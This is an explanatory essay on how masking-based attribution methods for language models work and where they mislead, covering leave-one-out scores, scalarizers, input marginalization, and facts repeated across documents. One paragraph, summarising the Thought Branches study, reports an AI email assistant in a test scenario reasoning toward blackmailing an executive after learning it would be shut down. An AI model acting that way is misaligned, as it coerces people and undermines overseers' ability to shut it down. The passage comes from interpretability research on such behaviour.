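# When masking-based explanations of a language model fail to track what drives its answer

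## How a masking-based explanation is computed and what it claims

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It writes an answer by choosing one token after another. The prompt often contains documents, and a reader may want to know which parts of them the answer depended on. To produce a masking-based explanation, someone masks (removes or replaces) one part of the prompt, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, then repeats this for each of the other parts. The explanation ranks the parts by how much masking each one changed the output. Researchers also call this procedure occlusion, ablation or perturbation. Much of its appeal is that it needs no access to the model's inner workings.

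The idea behind masking is older than today's chatbots. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies it as the basis of 26 published methods for explaining machine-learning models, including the most widely used ones, and traces it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Under that method, a circumstance is at least part of the cause of an effect if the effect occurs when the circumstance is present and doesn't occur when only that circumstance is missing.

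So the ranking is a narrower causal claim than it may look. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the passages that caused a model to write a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds the passages that support the statement. Masking is meant for contributive attribution. The two kinds give different results when a model misreads its source, because one passage caused the false statement but nothing in the prompt supports it.

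### A worked example

In this example, the prompt is three sentences and a question: "Mara moved to Lisbon in March. She works as a nurse. Her brother lives in Oslo. In which city does Mara live?" The model answers "Lisbon". Mara is invented, so the model cannot know the answer from its training. The probabilities below are also invented, for illustration.

First, run the model on the whole prompt and note the probability of "Lisbon", here 0.90. Then delete the first sentence, leave everything else as it stood, and note the probability of the same word. With the only mention of Lisbon gone and Oslo still in the text, it falls to 0.02. Put the first sentence back, delete the second and repeat, and finally do the same with the third. The leave-one-out score of each part compares its run with the run on the whole prompt:

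score of part i = log p(answer | full input) − log p(answer | input without part i)

For the first sentence this is log 0.90 − log 0.02, which in natural logarithms is −0.105 + 3.912 = 3.807.

| Sentence removed | Probability of "Lisbon" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | |
| Mara moved to Lisbon in March. | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| She works as a nurse. | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Her brother lives in Oslo. | 0.95 | −0.05 |

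A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a score of 3.81 means removing the sentence made the answer 45 times less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant when removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two, which corresponds to a score of at least 0.69 or at most −0.69. Only the first sentence meets this threshold. The sentence about the brother names a competing city, so removing it makes "Lisbon" slightly more likely, which gives the sentence a negative score.

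### The unit, the replacement and the output measure

Three decisions went into that table, and different decisions would have given different numbers.

One choice is the unit, the piece of text removed at a time, which can be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole passage. If the example had used words, deleting "Lisbon" alone might have brought the probability to 0.03 (a score of 3.40), and deleting "moved" might have brought it to 0.85 (a score of 0.06). The word scores need not add up to the sentence's 3.81, though in practice they can come close. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) compared the score of a paragraph with the sum of its sentences' scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, and found a correlation of 0.97. Smaller units show more detail but require more runs. To limit the runs, MExGen, the system in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative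 Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), scores large units first and splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, so a sentence that scores near zero in the first pass never gets word scores.

Another choice is the replacement, which is whatever goes where the removed part was. Deletion leaves nothing there. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, delete single words, so "This is a great movie" becomes "is a great movie". Other options are a mask symbol, a neutral word or a synonym. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, uses a second language model to fill in the missing word so that the sentence stays readable.

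A word's score depends on what replaces it, so the same word in the same prompt can have different scores without either being a mistake. Deleting "Lisbon" from the example compares a sentence that names a city with one that doesn't. If "Berlin" replaces it instead, the model will presumably answer "Berlin". If the probability of "Lisbon" then drops to 0.001, the score is 6.80, twice what deletion gave.

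Covert and colleagues argue that the principled way to replace masked input is to average the model's output over everything that could fill the gap, weighting each possibility by how likely it is given the rest of the input. They show that this is the only form of removal consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, don't endorse any one replacement. In their view, every attribution method makes assumptions, and we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only if both made the same choices. I see no way around the survey's practical advice to state those choices next to the scores.

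The last decision is which output measure to use, meaning the number that represents the answer when two runs are compared. The example used the log-probability of a one-word answer. For longer responses, Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the user select a single statement and score only that, keeping the earlier part of the response as input. The measure must also register small changes. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate film reviews as positive or negative and give its confidence as a number, and concluded that these outputs were too coarse for word-by-word scores to mean much. If the output is the same with and without a word, that word scores zero, even if removing it nearly changed the model's verdict.

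### Scoring the old answer or comparing a new one

There are two quite different ways to turn a text output into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that does this a scalarizer, and they tested six.

The Log Prob scalarizer keeps the original answer fixed instead of having the model generate a new one. It gives the model the altered prompt, computes the log-probability of each token of the original answer given the tokens before it, and averages these values. Averaging reduces the effect of a change in a single token. If the probability of only one token in a ten-token answer falls from 0.90 to 0.02, the total log-probability drops by 3.81 but the average drops by only 0.38.

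The other five have the model write a new answer to the altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the old one. Sim turns both texts into vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. BERT uses BERTScore, a standard similarity measure. BART and SUMM use a second model's probability of producing the old answer from the new one, and Log NLI uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. These five work when a company sells access to a model that returns only text.

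In an example from the MExGen paper, the context states that Beyoncé was "born and raised in Houston", and the model, asked where she was born, replies that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the words "and raised" in the context, it replies that she was born in Houston. The similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.4, although the answer is still correct. Conversely, if an edit lowers the probability of "Lisbon" from 0.90 to 0.60 and the model still writes "Lisbon", the log-probability score is 0.41 but the text comparison shows no change.

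The choice affects the rankings. On news summaries written by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the scores from Log Prob had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those from the five text comparisons (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation between Sim and BERT was 0.91. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available, because the resulting explanations did well on most of the measures used to check them.

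### Masking many parts at once

Leave-one-out scores come from prompts with a single gap. Two families of methods also look at prompts with many.

The first fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the language model's behaviour on masked versions of one prompt. LIME, which dates from 2016, is the best-known example. Write zᵢ = 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. The surrogate is then

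predicted output = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

and the fitted weights w serve as the scores. ContextCite draws random subsets of the sentences, runs the model on each, and records the probability p of the original response, rescaled as log(p / (1 − p)) so that it is not confined between 0 and 1. It then fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of them to zero. Because a response usually depends on few sentences, a small number of runs can do: in one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs covered a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response there, and removing both had about the effect of the two separate removals added together, which is the situation a linear formula can describe. The random subsets leave out half the sentences on average, so a ContextCite weight describes a sentence's effect in a heavily thinned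 prompt. MExGen's variant of LIME, called C-LIME, removes only a few units at a time and stays closer to the prompt the user wrote.

The second family uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The method starts with every part of the input missing, adds the parts one by one, and credits each part with the change in output when it is added. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey give a small example in which the output is x₁ × x₂, both inputs are 1, and "missing" means 0. The first input added leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each input averages ½ over the two orders. The values always sum to the total change in output between the empty and the full input, which is 1 here. A leave-one-out score is the credit a part would get if it were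 always added last. Computing the full average requires many runs because d parts have 2^d subsets, which is over a million for 20 parts, so in practice people estimate the value from a sample. A linear surrogate fitted with one particular weighting of the subsets has exactly the Shapley values as its weights, so the two families overlap.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how much the extra work helps by removing the top-ranked parts of the input step by step, up to a fifth of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. For DistilBART on one news dataset, leave-one-out scored 13.1 on their summary measure, C-LIME 13.6 and a Shapley-based method 13.8. The gaps were similarly modest on most of the other models and tasks.

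### Faster estimates of the same score

Leave-one-out scoring takes one run per part plus one for the full prompt, which is a lot of computation for a large model and a long document. Liu and colleagues reduce it with several shortcuts. Storing intermediate results for the text before each removed part saves about half the computation and leaves the scores unchanged. Scoring paragraphs first, and then only the sentences inside the highest-scoring paragraphs, saves more, as does scoring with a smaller model from the same family. Combined, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Because the smaller model's scores describe that model and not the large one, Liu and colleagues check them against the large model's exact scores.

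In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that estimates the leave-one-out values of all tokens to within a chosen error. The number of model evaluations it needs depends on that error and not on the length of the prompt. This theoretical guarantee assumes a form of stability, which roughly means that the output changes smoothly as one gradually turns tokens down, and that complicated joint effects fade quickly. They tested the algorithm on a model with about a billion parameters.

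Both papers reduce the computation needed to get the score without changing what it means. Any problem with a particular interpretation of an exact leave-one-out score therefore applies equally to a fast estimate of it.

### Needed, enough and faithful

A part of the prompt is needed for an answer if removing only that part changes the answer. It is enough for the answer if the answer stays the same when that part is kept and the rest is removed or varied. In ordinary speech, saying that an answer was "based on" part of the prompt doesn't distinguish between the two.

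Suppose a model decides whether to flag the message "Invoice overdue". Under one instruction it flags any message that contains either word (OR), and under another it flags only messages that contain both (AND). The output measure is 1 if the model flags the message and 0 if it doesn't. We mask only the words of the message and keep the instruction fixed.

| | Either word suffices (OR) | Both words required (AND) |
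|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output with "invoice" only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with "overdue" only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of "invoice" | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of "overdue" | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Is each word needed? | no | yes |
| Is each word enough? | yes | no |

Under OR, the message was flagged only because of these two words, yet both score 0. Under AND, both score 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output can change by only 1. All four scores correctly give the effect of deleting one word while the other stays, which tests whether the word is needed. It would be a mistake to conclude from the zeros that the output didn't depend on the message.

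An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on, whether or not it looks plausible to a person. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERT scalarizer better captured how the model had produced its summary, while 35% chose Log Prob, although only Log Prob uses the model's own probabilities. The paper notes that this measures perception, not fidelity.

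The usual alternative is to test an explanation by removing the parts it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the resulting drop in log-probability as one of their two measures. They point out that no method can beat leave-one-out when only one part is removed, because the test then repeats the measurement that produced the leave-one-out scores. Passing such a test confirms that the deletion has the stated effect, but not that the deletion was the right thing to measure.

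A leave-one-out score correctly measures the effect of one particular edit, but it may not show what drove the answer. For example, the model may be able to recover what the mask hid from the neighbouring words, a second statement of the same fact, or its training. A replacement may keep the meaning but lose an exact word the task requires. Some words may affect the answer only in combination, and others may be enough to produce it without being needed. Text with gaps may also be unlike anything the model was trained to read.

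## Predictable words, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons"

Some words are hard to hide because the surrounding words make them predictable. A language model, like most people, can fill the gap in "___ air balloons". The score then in effect compares the original sentence with itself, so the word scores close to zero. The best-documented case involves a method that two groups proposed in 2020 to make masking more accurate.

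### Filling the gap with likely words

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) worried that a sentence with a token blanked out is unlike the sentences a classifier was trained on. Their example is a line from a film review, "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers the probability to 0.890. A comma carries no sentiment, so they attribute the drop to the disrupted sentence.

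Their remedy, input marginalization, puts real words in the gap. BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of standing there. The classifier then runs on the sentence with each candidate in place, and the method averages the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities:

average output = Σ P(w | rest of the sentence) × f(sentence with w in the gap)

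Here f is the classifier's probability for its original verdict, and the sum runs over the candidates w. For the comma, the candidates include "a" (BERT probability 0.009, classifier output 0.977) and "not" (0.002 and 0.457). "Not" would change the verdict, but it is so unlikely there that it hardly affects the average. The word's score is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of this average, where the log-odds of a probability p are log₂(p / (1 − p)).

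*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) uses the same idea but subtracts the plain probabilities. The method works especially well in one of the paper's examples, where a classifier correctly rates the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deleting "forced" gives the word a low score, presumably because what remains is still an insult. But BERT fills the gap with words such as "warm" and "beautiful", either of which lowers the probability of a negative rating to below 0.001, so "forced" gets a high score. This works because the missing word was hard for BERT to predict. In 100 draws, its most frequent suggestion, "familiar", came up only nine times.

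Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization gave better explanations on two tests. In the first, they replaced the highest-scoring words of 700 film-review sentences, up to a fifth of each sentence, with words drawn from BERT, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability as it fell. A smaller area means the influential words were ranked nearer the top. Input marginalization scored 0.497, against 0.528 when scores were computed with a padding symbol and 0.517 with a symbol for unknown words. The second test used sentiment tags that people had given to individual words. Of the words tagged as matching the verdict, 72% were among the ten highest-scoring words of their sentence, against 64% with the padding symbol, and neutral words scored lower on average (0.053 against 0.175). Harbecke and Alt did not claim that their explanations were better. They showed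 that their scores differ from deletion scores, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.60 depending on the task, and wrote that no general evaluation for explanation methods exists.

### Why the score shrinks

The original word is itself one of BERT's candidates. Suppose BERT gives it probability p. Write f for the classifier's output on the original sentence and g for its average output over all the other candidates, weighted by their relative probabilities. In Harbecke and Alt's version the score is then

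score = f − [p·f + (1 − p)·g] = (1 − p)·(f − g)

The factor f − g is the change in the classifier's output when another word replaces this one, which is what most people would take the score to mean. The other factor, 1 − p, depends only on BERT. Because f and g both lie between 0 and 1, the score cannot exceed 1 − p.

In an example from *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021), BERT assigns "hot" a probability of 0.9997 from the other words in the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". The score of "hot" therefore cannot exceed 0.0003, even if the classifier's answer depends entirely on that word.

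The invented numbers below compare such a word with two others. The classifier's output on the original sentence is 0.95 in every row.

| Word | p | Average output with other candidates | Score in probabilities | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive, easy to predict | 0.9997 | 0.05 | 0.00027 | 0.008 |
| Decisive, hard to predict | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 5.99 |
| Nearly irrelevant, hard to predict | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.0095 | 0.27 |

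The two decisive words matter equally to the classifier, but their scores differ by a factor of more than 2,000 when measured in probabilities and about 700 in log-odds. The ranking is also wrong, because the nearly irrelevant word scores more than thirty times as high as the decisive word that BERT can predict.

The limit of 0.0003 does not apply exactly to the log-odds that Kim and colleagues report, because small changes in probability near 0 or 1 can produce large changes in log-odds. If the classifier's output were 0.9999 instead of 0.95, the predictable word would score about 1.9, which is no longer near zero, though the hard-to-predict decisive word would score about 15.

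Words this predictable are common. Pham and colleagues masked single words in three datasets: film reviews (SST), pairs of sentences in which the second may follow from or contradict the first (e-SNLI), and questions about passages of roughly 300 tokens (MultiRC). BERT's first guess was the original word 49%, 59% and 65% of the time, respectively. When BERT guessed correctly, it assigned the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86, so the classifier's own behaviour is scaled by a factor of only 0.14 to 0.19. BERT also restored 41% to 69% of the words that people had marked as important.

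A better fill-in model makes the problem worse. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example dropped from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They counted this as an improvement because neither word should affect a film's rating. They may well be right about those two words, but a fill-in model that has learned to predict "film" would lower its score in the same way if the classifier relied on it heavily.

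The near-zero score is correct if it is read as Harbecke and Alt describe it, as the value of the information a word adds, because "hot" adds almost nothing to a sentence that already contains "air balloons". It is also the kind of average that Covert and colleagues recommend on grounds of probability theory. The score becomes misleading when someone takes it to show which words the classifier uses. Pham and colleagues argue that even with a perfect fill-in model, predictable words would score near zero.

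One fix is to leave the original word out of the average, which removes the factor 1 − p and keeps f − g. Pham and colleagues reject this because the remaining candidates for "hot", such as "compressed" and "open", have a combined probability of only 0.0003, so the classifier would again be running on unlikely text. They think the method may be more useful for whole phrases. With all of "hot air balloons" masked, BERT would presumably divide its probability among balloons, planes and rockets.

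### The re-test

If the scores of predictable words come from BERT rather than the classifier, changing the classifier should not change them. Pham and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers. In the balloon example, the task is to compare the sentence with "A group of people prepare cars for racing". The scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" were near zero before the change and stayed there in three separate randomizations. The contrast with deletion is milder over whole datasets. On film reviews, randomization flipped the sign of 62% of the input-marginalization scores and 71% of the deletion scores, so most input-marginalization scores do depend on the classifier.

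They also found that the test Kim and colleagues had used favours Kim and colleagues' own method. Scores computed by replacing words with BERT's suggestions did well on a test that replaces words the same way, and scores computed by deleting words did well on a test that deletes them. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better.

| Dataset and fill-in model | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Deletion scores |
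|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, BERT | replaces them | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | replaces them | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | deletes them | 0.498 | 0.442 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | replaces them | 0.480 | 0.500 |

Pham and colleagues compared four methods, including two that use the padding symbol and the unknown-word symbol. Input marginalization came first in every test that replaces words and last in every test that deletes them, so neither kind of test can show which scores are more faithful. This reversal greatly weakens Kim and colleagues' first result, and Pham and colleagues expect the same bias in several related measures. Kim and colleagues' comparison with the sentiment tags does not have this flaw, but it measures agreement with people,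 and a method that gives low scores to predictable words will give low scores to many neutral ones anyway.

For a fairer comparison, they used the remove-and-retrain test, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. The experimenter scores every word in the training and test examples with the explanation method, then deletes the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of the words from each example, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If the method found the words that matter, the new classifier should do badly. Retraining addresses the objection that accuracy fell only because the classifier had never seen text with gaps. However, the retrained classifier is not the one whose predictions needed explaining.

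On film reviews, where the classifier scored 92.6% with all words present, the average accuracy of five retrained classifiers was:

| Share of words deleted | Chosen by deletion scores | Chosen by input marginalization | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |

Both methods clearly beat random choice, and they perform about equally well. Only the difference at 10% was statistically significant (p = 0.037). Three more comparisons, in which BERT's suggestions replaced the deleted words, showed no significant difference. One significant result in six comparisons is weak evidence that deletion is better, but the results don't support the claim that input marginalization is better.

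Input marginalization also mostly did worse at identifying the words that people had highlighted, which is a test of plausibility. The gap was widest on the long passages of MultiRC, where input marginalization recovered 6% of the highlighted words and deletion recovered 29%. We would expect this from the derivation, because a longer text gives BERT more context for predicting a masked word.

Pham and colleagues give a second reason why the careful replacement brought no gain, which is that deleting one word did little damage. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, whereas LIME, which removes about half the words at a time, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. So they also tried BERT's suggestions in LIME, filling each gap with the single most likely word, and this did help. When they deleted the top 30% of words and retrained, accuracy was 70.8% with the BERT version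 of LIME and 77.5% with the ordinary one (lower is better). The BERT version did better in all nine such comparisons, sometimes by very little, but it agreed no better with human highlights.

Filling in the removed words with BERT helps LIME but not leave-one-out because broken text is a bigger problem when half the words are missing. Predictability is probably also a smaller problem for LIME, since many of the samples that lack "hot" also lack "air" or "balloons", which leaves BERT less to guess from.

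### When the explained model fills the gap itself

In these experiments, one model filled the gap and another gave the verdict. With a large language model, there may be no fill-in tool, and "hot" may simply be deleted. Deletion keeps a fill-in model from putting the word back, but the language model can still infer from "air balloons" what kind of balloon the text is about and give the same answer. As in the "Invoice overdue" example, the low score means that the word wasn't needed, but the answer may still depend on the balloons being hot-air balloons.

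Models can restore hidden text when asked, within limits. Guo, Huang and Fang (2026), in *Can MLLMs "Read" What is Missing?*, masked text in images of documents and web pages and had models fill it in. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 64 out of 100 on short items such as years and names, and 32 on paragraphs. Because people chose masked passages that could be determined from the rest of the page, these scores don't show how often a model could restore a randomly chosen word.

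A model may also restore a word from memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests for memorized exam questions by blanking the longest content word in each question and flagging the question as contaminated if the model supplies exactly that word. The rationale is that a random guess would succeed about 0.002% of the time. But random guessing is a very low baseline, since BERT restored about half the words in ordinary film reviews without needing to have memorized them. An exact match may therefore show only that the word was easy to predict.

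For explanations, it matters more whether the answer survives the deletion. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) had three models write programs for 50 problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site, while deleting more and more of each problem's description. After ten rounds of deletion, 85% of the programs still passed the tests, about as many as with the full text. When a neutral word replaced the descriptive function name, 65% passed. The paper reports deleting 90% of the prompt, but the procedure it describes, removing 10% of the remaining words ten times, would leave about 35%. Either way, deleting any single word of the description would rarely have changed whether a program passed, so nearly all the words would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure.

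Many of these problems were probably in the models' training data, so it is hard to tell how much the models inferred from the remaining words and how much they had memorized. Even after Ismailov and Asanova swapped words such as "max" and "min", which changes the task, 46% of the programs passed the tests for the original problem.

Other work suggests that the ability varies with the model and with how the text is masked. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) masks random words or whole radio calls in pilots' conversations and has small open models assess the traffic. Mistral-7B's performance declined gradually as more words were masked, while Qwen-2.5-7B was particularly sensitive to the loss of whole calls. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) shows models only the answer choices of a multiple-choice test. One model saw four body systems, of which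 the endocrine system was the correct choice, and worked out that the question was about producing hormones. In such a case, deleting the entire question could leave the answer unchanged.

Misspelling a word is not the same as removing it. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words and measured how closely a Llama model's internal representation of each scrambled word matched that of the original. With light scrambling, the match was nearly perfect, and removing all the surrounding words made little difference, so the model was relying mainly on the letters. If a misspelled word scores low, the likely reason is that the model could still recognize it.

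Models can't always make up for missing words. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and" consistently lowered accuracy on two benchmarks, most of all where the answer depended on small facts in a long text. A model can also guess a masked word incorrectly. *Delta* (2025) gives the example of a prompt about a moldy banana on a table. If "moldy" is masked and the model is asked for the banana's colour, it may answer "yellow", the usual colour, when "brown" would be a better answer. "Moldy" would then get a high score, as it should. The model's guess hides a word's influence only when it leads to the same answer as the original word.

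None of these studies compares the score a masked prompt word receives with how well a model can restore that word. Two papers come close, but they deal with sentences in a model's own reasoning, the text it writes before giving an answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut a model's reasoning off just before a given sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those it reached when the sentence was in place. The model often wrote much the same sentence again, which gave little evidence of whether the sentence mattered, so they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. Pham and colleagues rejected this fix for single words, and it has a similar weakness here, because the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations qualify.

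In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that a removed idea can also return several sentences later. They studied reasoning that ended in blackmail, from a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. When they checked only the next sentence for a repeat of the removed idea, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they counted only runs in which the idea never came back, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as important, while sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect.

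A similar check for prompt words could have the explained model fill each gap and record the probability it gives to the original word. Where that probability is high, a low score is not evidence that the word was unimportant. The check would be imperfect, because a model that can fill in a missing word when asked may not use that word when answering a different question.

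## A fact stated in several places in a document

If a document states a fact more than once, a model can still read it elsewhere when one copy is masked. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long report on a survey of voters. The question asks for the largest share who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections", and the answer, 92%, comes from a chart on page 7. The figure also appears in the text of page 7, in a second chart and in a sentence on page 34. If the first chart is masked, the model will probably still answer 92%. The chart then scores near zero, as each word of "Invoice overdue" does under the OR instruction, even if the model originally took the number from it.

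The zero correctly shows that the answer did not need that chart. Masking all four places would show whether the answer depended on the document giving the figure at all, but not which of the four the model read. Yuan and colleagues call these three questions region necessity, fact dependence and source attribution, and their masking experiments compare the first two.

### What counts as a copy

A fact unit is a single fact needed to derive the answer, such as "FY2015 net income = 629,551". A question answered by looking up one number has one fact unit, and a question about a ratio has two. Yuan and colleagues exclude questions that draw on the whole document, such as how many line plots a report contains, because the answer isn't in any particular place.

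An instance of a fact unit is any region (a paragraph, a group of table cells, a chart) that establishes the fact by itself. Benchmark builders usually mark one or a few instances as the evidence, called the gold. Every other instance is a copy. A strict copy gives the same value for the same entity, such as "fully 92%" for "92%". A loose copy supports the same conclusion less exactly, such as "about a third" for 33%. Two passages that establish the fact only when combined are not copies, and neither is a pointer such as "see page 16".

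The equivalent evidence set of a fact unit u is then

E(u) = {gold instances of u} ∪ {strict copies of u}

For the 92% figure this set has four members. To test whether an answer depends on u, one masks every member.

### How common copies are

Yuan and colleagues looked for repeated facts in two sets of questions. MMLongBench-Doc asks about long PDFs, and 154 of the 160 questions in their test sample had facts with a definite location. In 19.5% of these 154, a required fact had a strict copy outside the gold evidence. MMDocRAG supplies 15 candidate passages and images with each question, and in 28% of 196 questions, a candidate outside the gold evidence was enough to establish a required fact. The higher rate is unsurprising, since a search for relevant passages tends to return those that repeat the same fact.

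How often a fact is repeated depends on the type of document. Yuan and colleagues pooled the test sample with a smaller development sample and found copies for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports but only 1 of 24 about tutorial slides. For about half of the test questions with copies, the copy was in a different medium from the gold, typically a sentence repeating a value from a chart.

A language model, Claude, made all of these annotations, following a written protocol and searching mainly through the documents' text. Two people independently re-annotated 60 questions without seeing its labels. For each benchmark, Claude had labelled 15 of these questions as having copies and 15 as having none. The reviewers confirmed all 15 positive labels for MMLongBench-Doc and 13 of 15 for MMDocRAG, where they judged the other two copies to be loose. But in each benchmark, both reviewers found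 copies for two of the 15 questions labelled as having none. Correcting for these missed copies raises the rates to 30–33% and 34–36%. The correction is imprecise because it depends on few questions (the 95% interval for the share of missed copies runs from 4% to 38%), but the estimate of one in five is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Masking one place and masking all of them

For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 controls whose key words or numbers appeared only in the gold region. Each model received six pages: the gold page, the page with the copy if there was one, and unrelated pages from the same document. Three models received page images with grey boxes over the masked lines. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, received text with a placeholder for each masked passage. They counted only the questions that a model answered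 correctly when nothing was masked, which left 25 to 32 of the 56 facts with copies for each model.

| Model | Copy items | Still correct, gold masked | Still correct, every annotated instance masked | Correct under the gold mask, wrong under the full mask | Controls still correct, gold masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 25 (86%) | 9 (31%) | 16 (55%) | 8 of 51 (16%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 20 (77%) | 8 (31%) | 12 (46%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
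| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 30 (94%) | 17 (53%) | 13 (41%) | 25 of 75 (33%) |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 19 (76%) | 5 (20%) | 14 (56%) | 5 of 44 (11%) |

For 41% to 56% of the copy items, masking the gold region left the answer correct even though the answer depended on the fact. Yuan and colleagues read all 16 such cases for Qwen2.5-VL and found that each answer was genuinely wrong under the full mask; one changed from 92 to 72. Covering the same area of randomly chosen lines changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the larger mask does not by itself explain the errors. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL's 55% runs from 37% to 75%, but the lower bound is above 22% for every model.

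The evidence is weaker for InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Before the experiment, Yuan and colleagues decided to consider masking valid for a model only if at most 20% of its controls survived the gold mask, not counting those it could answer without the document. InternVL3 narrowly failed at 20.4%, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed at 28.4%. The fact was still available in the input, for example in a picture, in 8 of InternVL3's 11 surviving controls and 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 19. GPT-6.1 Sol's other five answers apparently came from its training. This explanation came after the results, but it is plausible. Undetected copies of a fact would make the effect look smaller, because an answer that survives both masks doesn't count towards it.

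Yuan and colleagues made sure that a copy was in the input, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. They also found that, for half of the questions with a copy on another page, a standard keyword search returned both the gold page and a copy among its top five pages. Roughly, if a fifth of questions have copies, half of those have a copy retrieved into the prompt, and half of the resulting answers behave as in the table, single-region masking would hide a dependence on the document for about 5% of questions. With the whole document in the prompt, the figure would be nearer 10%. It would be much higher for financial reports.

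Misreading the test can make a system discard correct answers. EVICT, a method for deciding when a model should abstain, masks the region the model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the gold region, EVICT would withhold 86% of its correct answers on the copy items and 16% on the controls. The real rate is unknown because only 18% of the regions Qwen2.5-VL cited overlapped an instance of the fact.

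Copies of a fact can also affect which questions end up in a benchmark. DocAttriBench identifies its gold regions by masking one page element at a time and filters out ambiguous cases. Of the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues annotated, it kept 78 of the 115 without copies but only 11 of the 30 with them. The researchers had no access to the filtering records, so this is only an association, but it suggests that the benchmark has too few of the cases where single-region masking is least reliable.

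### How ContextCite splits the credit

Methods that mask many parts at once can detect copies, because in some runs only one copy is left. The credit that each copy receives depends on how many others there are. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of k copies is present and 0 otherwise, and a linear surrogate is fitted to random subsets that keep each part with probability ½, as in ContextCite. The weight of a copy is the average output with it minus the average output without it. With it, the output is always 1. Without it, the output is 0 only when the other k − 1 copies are missing too, which has probability (½)^(k−1). So

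weight of each copy = 1 − [1 − (½)^(k−1)] = (½)^(k−1)

| Places stating the fact | Leave-one-out score of each | Surrogate weight of each | Sum of the weights | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

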